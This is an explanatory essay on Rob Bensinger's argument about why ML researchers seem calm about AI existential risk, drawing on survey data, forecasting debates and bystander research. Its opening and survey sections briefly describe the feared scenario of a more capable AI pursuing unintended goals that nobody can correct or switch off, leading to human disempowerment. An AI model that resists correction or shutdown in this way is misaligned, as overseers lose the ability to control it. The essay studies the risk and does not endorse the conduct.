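# Rob Bensinger's four mindset disagreements about existential risk from AI

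## The post and the puzzle it tries to explain

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* is an essay Rob Bensinger published in April 2023 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites whose users write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies those dangers. "ML" is machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems. The essay is mostly about psychology. Surveys suggest that many ML researchers see a real chance that ML research will end in disaster, and Bensinger asks why they seem so calm about it.

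Bensinger uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that could automate every human cognitive ability. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss to humanity's future. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. People who fear AGI mostly fear that alignment will fail, and that a system more capable than its makers will pursue something nobody intended, with nobody able to correct it or switch it off.

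### The puzzle

Bensinger had already complained in 2022 that good ideas about AGI spread slowly through the ML field. This post starts from a different observation, which is that the field's inaction seems to him to come less from a confident belief that AGI will go well or is far off than from an unspoken sense that things go well by default and that nobody needs to change course until the evidence against this is overwhelming.

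Bensinger is puzzled by the people he thinks are most common in ML, who either have not thought much about the risk from AI or see some reasons for alarm and some for comfort and end up moderately worried. Some researchers have definite reasons for expecting a good outcome, and he thinks they are wrong but is not puzzled by them. He does not argue that extinction is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should take priority. If an AGI catastrophe were very unlikely, he would not want it to get major attention, because other powerful technologies are on the way and other things could also ruin civilisation.

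Bensinger finds it odd how heavily these people rely on the word "maybe": maybe AI will stall near human level for decades, or maybe a superintelligence could not invent any drastic new technology. Suppose a researcher takes both possibilities seriously and therefore puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% instead of 50%. The 10% already accounts for her doubts, so she cannot use them again as a reason to treat 10% as nothing.

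Bensinger's own estimate is far higher. He calls extreme disaster very likely and says he is looking for any hope of survival at all. But the argument does not depend on the reader sharing that view, since it asks people only to take their own middling probabilities seriously. He offers four habits of thought as an explanation of why they do not:

1. Researchers predict modest effects from AGI because modest predictions sound sober, although a cautious decision would allow for large effects.
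2. They wait for a "fire alarm", a signal that would make it socially acceptable to worry aloud, and Bensinger doubts that one will ever come.
3. They treat AGI as one more ML system of the kind they know, without ever claiming outright that it resembles those systems in the ways that matter.
4. They think about extinction in "far mode", as something abstract and symbolic, and not in "near mode", as a concrete event that would kill their own families.

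Bensinger writes that these disagreements explain the situation "partly (though not completely)", and he hopes that a field able to discuss them openly could correct itself.

### The surveys behind it

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the larger of the two surveys Bensinger cites, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 replies (17%) between June and August 2022. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then assigned probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent gave the worst outcome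 a probability of at least 10%.

AI Impacts also reports a median of 5% for that outcome, which is consistent with 48% of respondents answering 10% or more. A quarter answered 0%, which leaves about 27% somewhere in between. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it falls near the top of this in-between group, just below the answers of 10%. Since most people answer in round numbers, it is 5%. The mean is higher, at 14%, because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% of respondents put at least 50% on an extremely bad outcome, up from 3% in 2016.

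Bensinger ran the other survey himself, in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI topics at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied. One question was how likely the future is to turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. In the post he reports that 91% of respondents gave this a probability of at least 10%. The median answer was 30%.

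This second survey adds little to the puzzle, because its respondents mostly worked on AI risk and so are hardly examples of inaction. One reader on the EA Forum compared citing the figure to polling philosophers of religion to show that philosophers believe in God. MIRI staff also raised the overall result, with a median answer of 70% against 26% among respondents who named another employer. When Bensinger published the results, he warned that people who knew his views might have leaned towards them. Another survey from about the same time, with 75 replies from an overlapping set of organisations, found a median estimate of 10% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, although its question also covered deliberate misuse.

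Bensinger's only evidence for the other half of the puzzle, the calm, is his impression of how ML researchers talk on social media and in mainstream venues. Some of the 2022 survey answers support that impression. AI Impacts showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable machine will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-eight per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable. However, 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, which is hard to reconcile with indifference. Respondents seem to have been concerned, but not enough to change what they themselves worked on.

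### Who answers such a survey

Readers on LessWrong objected to how Bensinger had used the 48%. One pointed out that it was half of those who replied, not half of all researchers, and that worried researchers were probably more willing to reply. Another recalled that AI Impacts had tried not to advertise the survey as being about doom, but was still very concerned about the bias and said that "48% of researchers" needed correcting. Bensinger answered that he had thought the point obvious, and that he had changed the phrasing to "In a survey, X". The sentence now opens with the survey but still contains the phrase "48% of researchers". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to a later book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the more accurate "48 percent of respondents".

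With a 17% response rate, the response bias could be large. If everyone who didn't respond would have given less than 10%, the true share giving at least 10% would be under a tenth. Nobody thinks the bias is that large, but estimating its size requires further evidence.

Some came from a repeat of the survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 replies from researchers who had published in six venues, a response rate of 15%. Nearly everyone answered the question about five outcomes, and each person also received, at random, one of three questions that mention extinction directly.

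| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

On the question Bensinger had quoted, the share fell from 48% to 38% in a little over a year, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The wider pool of venues does not seem to have caused the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the new sample thought much as the others did. On the question about losing control, the share was still about half. Many respondents still gave double-digit probabilities, but support for a slowdown was limited. When asked what pace of progress over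 the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower one and 39% a faster one.

In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addressed the selection objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Some of the bias she could measure lowered the risk estimates, because people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risk numbers. Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Such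 people are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm.

That is a good defence of the median, but a weaker one of the figure Bensinger relied on, the share of respondents who answered 10% or above. So many respondents answer exactly 5% that the median can stay the same while the share above it changes a lot, as happened between 2022 and 2023. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher numbers, so if AI Impacts drew too many of them, the 38% would be somewhat too high, and Grace's check on the median might not reveal it. A moderate bias remains possible, but one large enough to remove the worry looks implausible.

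There are no newer figures for the same population. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as coming soon. The closest source from 2026 is a panel of AI experts rather than a sample of ML authors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

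### Whether the number is a belief

Even a representative survey would leave open what its answers mean. The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told *Scientific American*, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions invited baseless speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism for it.

A commenter on the EA Forum had made a similar point against Bensinger in 2023. The commenter suspected that most ML researchers hold no belief that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe, and that they will give a number if asked but don't consider extinction when deciding what to do. The commenter attributed this to epistemic conservatism, a distrust of strong conclusions that rest on abstract argument without direct data. Someone else suggested on LessWrong that a person who says 10% may distinguish only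 about three levels of probability, and may mean no more than "less than half". If these commenters are right, much of the puzzle goes away, because the researchers' calm behaviour doesn't contradict any firm belief.

The surveys contain some support for this. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher median probability in both 2022 and 2023, 10% against 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was being inconsistent, and AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be noise. That explanation became less plausible when the gap reappeared in 2023 with much larger samples.

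Ezra Karger and colleagues reported a far bigger effect of wording in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes their main project, a tournament that brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, between June and October 2022. They also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, they first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for an answer as "1 in X". The median dropped to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

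Grace doubts that ML researchers who write 5% mean something as small as 0.0001%. Someone who believed that, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1. The explanation would also have to cover answers of 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny fraction. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. A reader of the FAQ replied that she had missed how the effect works. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks AI doom is extremely unlikely but possible picks a number that sounds low on that scale, such as 5%, even though "one in twenty" doesn't sound low.

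The reader's account is plausible for some respondents, but a quarter of the 2022 sample wrote 0%, so many people who thought the danger negligible could and did say so. Karger's team also changed the format and the list of rare events at the same time, and the list alone may have lowered the answers. Their subjects were members of the public, and specialists may hold firmer views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in the tournament itself, four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. The obvious test would be to put the "1 in X" question to a large sample of ML authors, but nobody seems to have done so.

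Grace's reply is about the size of the number, but the EA Forum objection was about whether the number guides anything. Her best evidence against selection bias supports that objection. Her questionnaire illustrated the option for "very little" thought with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who chose it are very unlikely to have had a considered estimate of 5% before AI Impacts asked them for one. They fit one of Bensinger's descriptions of the typical researcher, the person who hasn't thought about it much, but it is hard to accuse them of ignoring their own estimate. His puzzle applies more strongly to respondents who had thought about the subject, gave 10% or more, and carried on as before, but the published surveys do not report how many did.

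## Cautious predictions and cautious decisions

Bensinger's first explanation for why people answer 10% and carry on as before is that "conservative" has two meanings. A conservative prediction is a forecast of modest change. A forecaster who predicts that AI will make offices somewhat more productive won't be thought a crank, and people will forgive her if she is wrong. A conservative decision leaves a safety margin, so it often means preparing for more change than anyone expects. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Bensinger argues that people building AGI should be conservative in the second sense, and not gamble the future on their technology having little effect.

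Bensinger takes the idea from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which he calls the first long discussion of alignment. Yudkowsky's example is a toll bridge. Too little traffic would ruin the people forecasting its revenue, so they are being conservative if they assume half as many drivers as expected. The danger for the engineers is too much traffic, so their conservative assumption is ten times as many drivers as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

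Yudkowsky drew a design rule from this. Designers should lean towards planning for an AI with its own advanced nanotechnology rather than one that helps people control traffic. An AI that stays friendly with that much power would probably stay friendly in charge of traffic, just as a bridge that can carry tanks can also carry a minivan, but the reverse may not hold. The rule works where the precautions for the severe case also serve the mild one. It works less well for one of the questions Bensinger raises, whether to pause AI development, because if AGI would have been harmless, a pause only delays its benefits. Deciding whether to pause therefore requires weighing the two cases by their probabilities.

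Bensinger also objects to calling modest predictions conservative, because this confuses "sounds normal" with "robust to uncertainty". He cites Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* for the claim that every consistent view of AI and technological progress has at least one wild implication, so a view that sounds normal throughout is probably vague where it would otherwise sound wild. In 2022 he had described one such view, in which AI creeps up to human level over 50 to 250 years and then takes another 50 to 250 years to become vastly superhuman. He thought many ML researchers talked as though they believed this, though hardly any argued for it. The view is a specific claim about speed, even though it sounds moderate, and a plan that relies on it fails if progress is faster.

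Bensinger's own alarm rests on his predictions rather than on safety margins. He expects AGI systems to build advanced nanotechnology within a few months to a few years of matching human scientists and engineers, and he considers disaster "not just a tail risk to hedge against".

### The arithmetic of raising the alarm

One reader on LessWrong asked for an explanation with numbers, and another gave one. The second reader assumed a 10% chance that AI destroys everything of value, and a speaker who must either raise the alarm or stay calm and whose words affect only what people think of the speaker. An alarmist who is proved right would gain 100 points, but the commenter counts this as 1 because everyone dies shortly afterwards. A calm speaker who is proved wrong would lose 200 points, which the commenter reduces to a loss of 1 for the same reason. An alarmist also gains 5 points from the attention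 and loses 5 for looking crazy. If nothing has happened after five years, the alarmist loses 5 points for looking wrong and the calm speaker gains 1.

| | Catastrophe (10%) | No catastrophe (90%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | +1 | −5 | 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4 |
| Stay calm | −1 | +1 | −0.1 + 0.9 = +0.8 |

The result depends on the discount for being dead. Without it, at the original 100 and 200 points, the alarm scores +5.5 and calm scores −19.1. A speaker who cares only about reputation should stay calm until the chance of catastrophe passes 75% with the discount, but only 2% without it. The commenter made the numbers up, but the asymmetry is real. Nobody gets credit for predicting extinction, so reputation is a worse guide for extinction than for a disaster that leaves survivors to assign blame.

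The commenter then supposed that the speaker's words do matter. Raising the alarm increases the chance of a serious response from 2% to 2.5%, and a serious response gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. The gain is the chance of catastrophe, times the added chance of a response, times the chance that the response works:

0.1 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

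In a world of eight billion people, that is an expected 800,000 lives, and a few points of embarrassment no longer count for anything.

Half a percentage point is a lot of influence for one researcher, but the conclusion holds for a much smaller figure. Even a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about the response would save 160 lives in expectation. The argument depends more on the assumption that raising the alarm helps at all. The commenter mentioned that it might draw resources away from other dangers, or make people less willing to listen later, and called these effects "probably second-order". But if an early alarm lowered the chance of a response by half a percentage point, the same calculation would give an equally large expected loss. A researcher who keeps quiet because she expects a warning to backfire is not making the mistake Bensinger describes.

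### How far the bridge comparison holds

One reply to this calculation was that treating a 10% risk as a 10% risk is not worst-case thinking, so "conservative" is the wrong word for it. Bensinger largely agrees. He writes elsewhere in the comments that he is "not actually calling for much 'conservatism'", which would mean hedging against one-in-a-thousand risks, as designers of bridges and cars routinely do. He is concerned with estimates nearer one in ten. In a 2022 footnote, he had similarly written that a plan need not survive one-in-a-million possibilities but should survive one-in-five ones. This makes his position easier to accept, but it also makes the toll bridge a poor illustration, because the engineers in that example are planning for far more than they expect.

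Bensinger's own example, a 2018 estimate by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, fits better. Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves extremely fast once it nears human level. Bensinger says that people who have adopted Christiano's views neither prepare for a hard takeoff nor explain why they think the chance should be lower. In his view, they treat "not what I mainly expect" as if it meant "laughably unlikely".

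A commenter agreed that a 10% chance of catastrophe calls for great care, but doubted that a conservative forecaster would ever arrive at 10%. Rules of thumb such as "existential catastrophes never happened before" and "novel technologies always plateau" might lead to a far lower figure. Bensinger answered that careful forecasting differs from assuming without argument that everything will stay normal. He also pointed to his own survey, which is weak support given who answered it.

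Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that it is safe, because nobody would be here to notice if it had already died out. A technology can also plateau at a dangerous level. Nuclear bombs stopped getting bigger in the 1960s but can still destroy a city. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

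Another commenter disputed the comparison with bridges. Engineers have plenty of data on traffic, the commenter wrote, and even without it they know what vehicles look like, so they can calculate the load of heavy trucks standing bumper to bumper in every lane. But ten people asked to define AGI would give ten different answers. Someone else said that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that your bridge will make traffic a million times faster. Bensinger replied that he was addressing people who have no confident objection to nanotechnology, and that the arguments for it fall short of proof but are good enough to make the scenario worth considering.

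The data objection seems half right. An engineer who had no idea what would cross her bridge couldn't assume light traffic, so she would build it stronger or refuse to open it. But knowing which vehicles will cross also lets her judge when the bridge is strong enough. With AGI, somebody can always imagine a worse danger. Bensinger uses probability to decide which dangers to guard against, including those with a one-in-five chance but not those with a one-in-a-million chance, so his argument works only if people can tell the two apart.

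### Epistemic conservatism

Violet Hour, the EA Forum user who doubted that ML researchers hold any stable belief about AI catastrophe, thinks people differ mainly in their epistemic conservatism rather than in their preference for cautious forecasts. An epistemic conservative may be willing to make extreme predictions but doubts that a long chain of reasoning about machines nobody has built is evidence of anything. On Violet Hour's scale, Bensinger is among the least conservative, the philosopher David Thorstad is considerably more conservative, and the "hard-nosed lab scientist with little patience for philosophy" is more conservative still.

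If that is right, Bensinger is wrong to assume that researchers share his picture of the possible outcomes and then choose badly. His advice that a researcher act on her 10% estimate achieves nothing if extinction is not among the outcomes she considers. Violet Hour suggests making the case for alignment from a more empirical starting point, or arguing openly about the drawbacks of epistemic conservatism.

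Violet Hour's essay *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* has a longer version of the argument. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck does well to calculate the odds of each hand, but someone who has never heard of a card game should ask what everyone is doing rather than start by assigning probabilities and picking the action with the best expected result. For long-range forecasts, Violet Hour would want to know that forecasters are accurate over short periods and why, and then would want some reason to think that distant events work similarly.

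Violet Hour nevertheless estimates the risk by multiplying three probabilities: a 98% chance that people build goal-directed superhuman AI (if AI transforms the world at all), a 7% chance that such systems' goals would mean human extinction if realised, and an 83% chance that the systems could realise them. The result is about 6%, though Violet Hour warns against taking the figures seriously. So a critic of such probabilities can still consider extinction possible and give an estimate close to the survey median. Epistemic conservatism explains why someone would have little confidence in that estimate, but not why they would treat the risk as zero.

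The empirical remedy is also limited, because the data that would settle the matter concern systems that do not exist yet. Bensinger proposed a better rule for sceptical empiricists in his 2022 footnote. He wrote that people who build a machine should be readier to investigate a claimed danger when it is more serious, but should not need less evidence to believe in it. A lab scientist can accept that rule without giving abstract arguments more credit than before.

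### The comparison with COVID

Violet Hour thinks Bensinger's distinction does fit the early decisions about COVID. Many people, including epidemiologists, said there was no good evidence that masks prevented infection. They knew masks might still help, but failed to suggest wearing them.

Another commenter on the EA Forum quoted the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the same period. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), Alexander argues that predicting the pandemic was hard. On 20 February 2020, Philip Tetlock's superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. Alexander blames journalists and the experts they quoted for how they handled their uncertainty. A journalist who thought the chance of disaster was 10% could have written a headline announcing a "ten percent chance" of a pandemic that would devastate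 the economy and kill hundreds of thousands, but many wrote about panic instead.

The journalist Kelsey Piper did what Bensinger asks of ML researchers. She wrote in early February that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might, then wrote an article urging people to buy food and supplies. Her advice was right although her forecast was wrong. Alexander also has some survey evidence that people act differently on similar probabilities. Frequent users of a forum about probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death, gave the procedure a 12% chance of working. A control group with no interest in the procedure gave it 15%. The probabilities cannot explain the difference in behaviour, though how much each group wanted a second life may explain some of it.

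Alexander's account of masks supports Violet Hour more than Bensinger. The US Centers for Disease Control had advised against masks for a decade, and Alexander traces this to a habit in medicine of treating "not proven in good randomised trials" as "doesn't work". This epistemic conservatism led directly to the bad decision. The habit arose for good reason, since observational studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, and randomised trials then showed that it raised their risk. But trials take time, and Alexander thought an 80% chance that masks worked was easily worth the cost of a piece of cloth.

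These examples are persuasive largely because caution requires little sacrifice in them. A columnist at UnHerd, a British news site, took up Alexander's point and added that people refuse to play Russian roulette even though they have an 83% chance of being fine. They lose nothing by refusing, whereas halting AI development would mean giving up a lot. Experts in February 2020 could also compare the outbreak with past epidemics and observe a city in lockdown.

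Someone who acts on every warning of a 10% risk will, if the warnings are accurate, act needlessly nine times in ten. Alexander praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for her early warnings about COVID, and mentions that she gave a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting an official projection of a million cases. There were about 30,000. He doesn't count this as a mistake, because the outbreak could have been much worse and warnings like hers may have helped to contain it. That is fair, but by this standard no single false alarm can discredit the person who raised it, so the only remaining check on such warnings is how burdensome it is to respond to them.

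### Risk estimates as a basis for policy

The most direct published challenge to acting on such estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They accept Bensinger's reasoning, writing that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society, but they do not believe anyone has good grounds for such an estimate. They also mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

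A forecaster can justify a probability with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as a car insurer does. She can also derive it from a theory, which partly works for asteroids because their size and frequency follow a known relationship. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a reference class nor a theory for extinction from AI. The third possible justification is the forecaster's track record, but they use a thought experiment to argue that it reveals little about rare events.

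Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he reports a one-in-a-million risk as 10,000 times larger than it is. His error affects only one event in a hundred and worsens his expected score very little each time. If his floor is ε, his average score is worse by roughly ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Chance variation in the scores is much larger than these differences, so the number of forecasts needed to tell the two forecasters apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. For a floor of 1%, that means about a hundred million forecasts and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

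This is a strong reason to distrust a forecast of 1%, but a weaker one to distrust a forecast of 10%. With a floor of 10%, the same formulas give roughly ten thousand and one million forecasts. Ten thousand is still a lot for one person, though not for a forecasting website. The harder problem is that someone who is good at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting what superintelligent machines would do.

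Many of the survey answers near 10% may reflect how little anyone knows about the danger. The EA Forum user bgarfinkel observes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. It can be reasonable to give such a risk something like a 10% chance on first hearing of it. If that is where the answers come from, they would be a good reason to fund research into the danger but a poor reason for a ban.

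Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, such as when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and forecasters can update numbers as news arrives. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question was resolved within weeks, and forecasters could watch the troops gather, so the example provides little evidence about their skill at predicting extinction.

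One of her examples supports both sides. She imagines a sceptic who puts AI risk at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in a hundred thousand to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, it is easy to make up inconsistent probabilities. But anyone can check these numbers and find the error, which would be impossible if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

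A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that even with better forecasts, a government choosing a policy would still need to know how much the policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, the baseline is what happens if nobody does anything. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable so that they will sell. The LessWrong calculation has the same gap. Its 10% gets most of the attention, but the result depends just as much on the 0.005 and the 0.2, which nobody has surveyed ML researchers about.

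Much of the remaining dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want restrictions, arguing that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Bensinger says the people building the technology have at least a duty to investigate, because everyone else shares the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another of their readers asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high, as Yudkowsky's engineers require of a bridge.

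## Waiting for a clear signal before acting

Someone who agrees that a 10% risk calls for precautions can still put them off, expecting the danger to be easier to judge later. Bensinger thinks many ML researchers are doing this, and he explains it through an essay about fire alarms, Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* he draws three claims from it:

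1. People are very bad at predicting when a technology will arrive unless it is almost here, and AGI is probably no exception.
2. There is no event that leaders of the field all expect to happen well before AGI, and that everyone could treat as the moment to start taking the risk seriously.
3. Many people are waiting for a social signal that they can worry about AGI without looking strange. That signal will probably never come, and worrying aloud will probably still be risky on the eve of AGI.

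In 2023 Bensinger still thought the first two claims were right. He hoped the third was false, because the field seemed to be starting to take AGI seriously, but he thought the habits Yudkowsky had described were still holding people back.

### Why there might be no alarm

Yudkowsky supports the first claim with two historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Two famous misjudgements don't establish how often experts get this wrong, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when they were right. He argues that the forecast feels the same to the forecaster in both cases. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI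 was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

The second claim depends on how ambiguous milestones are. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought. A sceptic can say of any later achievement that it, too, requires less general intelligence than people had thought. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as feats many people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed all of them, but people never widely agreed that any of them meant AGI was close.

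The third claim involves the fire alarm. Most alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people hesitate when they see the smoke and leave when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky concludes that they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that an alarm removes this fear by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is time to go and knows that everyone else knows. He suggests that readers who feel too uncertain about AGI to act imagine that everyone on Earth shared their estimate of when it will arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If acting now would then feel much easier, he argues, doubt about the timing is not what is stopping them.

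### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room and let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In eight groups of three, only three of the 24 students reported it, and only one within the first four minutes. If group members had acted as readily as students on their own, at least one person would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but this happened in only 38%. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

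The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their own worry, sees that the others look calm, and takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong. However, the students who stayed did not describe hiding any fear. Grace (2021), in a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes the original paper on what they said. Many had decided that the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the others. They may not have known their own motives, but Latané and Darley thought that the others' calm had changed what people believed they were seeing. The difference matters for ML because a researcher reassured by her colleagues' calm has no worry to voice, unlike one who stays quiet out of embarrassment.

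An earlier experiment by the same psychologists suggests another cause. Participants heard someone having a seizure in another room. Those who believed four other people could hear it too were less likely to help, although none of the others could see what they did. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the problem to somebody else, explains this more naturally than embarrassment does. Frank talk does less to fix that, because a researcher can be convinced that the danger is real and still think dealing with it is another person's job.

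Later research has found exceptions to the bystander effect. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that did not find the effect in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. It also cites an analysis of security camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which bystanders intervened in nine out of ten violent incidents. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* adds that the effect is weaker when the perpetrator is present. These exceptions may not help much with AGI because, as with the smoke, the danger is ambiguous and there is no attacker in view.

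The newer *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* looks more relevant because it reports that people were less willing to help when they could see someone more competent nearby. An ML researcher who knows that alignment specialists exist may reason the same way. But all these studies concern emergencies that last minutes, mostly among strangers, while ML researchers have had years to talk to one another.

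### Candour as a remedy

Bensinger had already blamed silence in his 2022 complaint about the field, writing that ML researchers who come to take the risk seriously usually don't announce it. He thought this was because AGI sounds weird, colleagues may take a warning as an attack on their field, and scientists have little tradition of holding back research because of its long-term effects. Researchers also want AI to sound important when they describe their own work, but modest when they want to seem serious. He urged people to be "way too blunt and candid" about what they think. In the 2023 post he added that one person speaking up may sometimes be enough to let others who were quietly worried speak up too.

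Some of Bensinger's evidence comes from working at MIRI in 2014, when Stephen Hawking put his name to an article about the dangers of AI and Elon Musk tweeted about them. He recalls that the article had almost no effect, while Musk had a huge one. A reader pointed out that Musk was reacting to *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, so the effect may have been due to careful academic writing. Bensinger agreed that the book was extremely important, but said that its contents were very strange even though its tone was academic. That description is fair, but it is better evidence for saying strange things than for saying them bluntly.

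Another possible explanation for the silence is that researchers' salaries depend on their not understanding the danger. Bensinger thinks this explains only a small part of it, because ML researchers could discuss AGI far more than they do without coming close to quitting, and many have other good job options and goals besides money. His argument applies less well to acting on the danger, since a pause in AI development would threaten many of their jobs. People can also avoid a subject for reasons other than pay. *Counteracting deliberate ignorance of academic bullying and harassment* describes bystanders who choose not to find out about misconduct because they expect to feel guilty if they know and do nothing.

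A reader who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab gave a different account. Mentioning AGI safety there, even over lunch, was a faux pas because it distracted people, implied that the team's work was harmful, and marked the speaker as a LessWrong type. The reader thought that most engineers take up a moral question when the people around them reward it, as happened with fairness in AI, and that good arguments make little difference. If so, candour can still help, but its effect depends more on who is speaking than on what they say.

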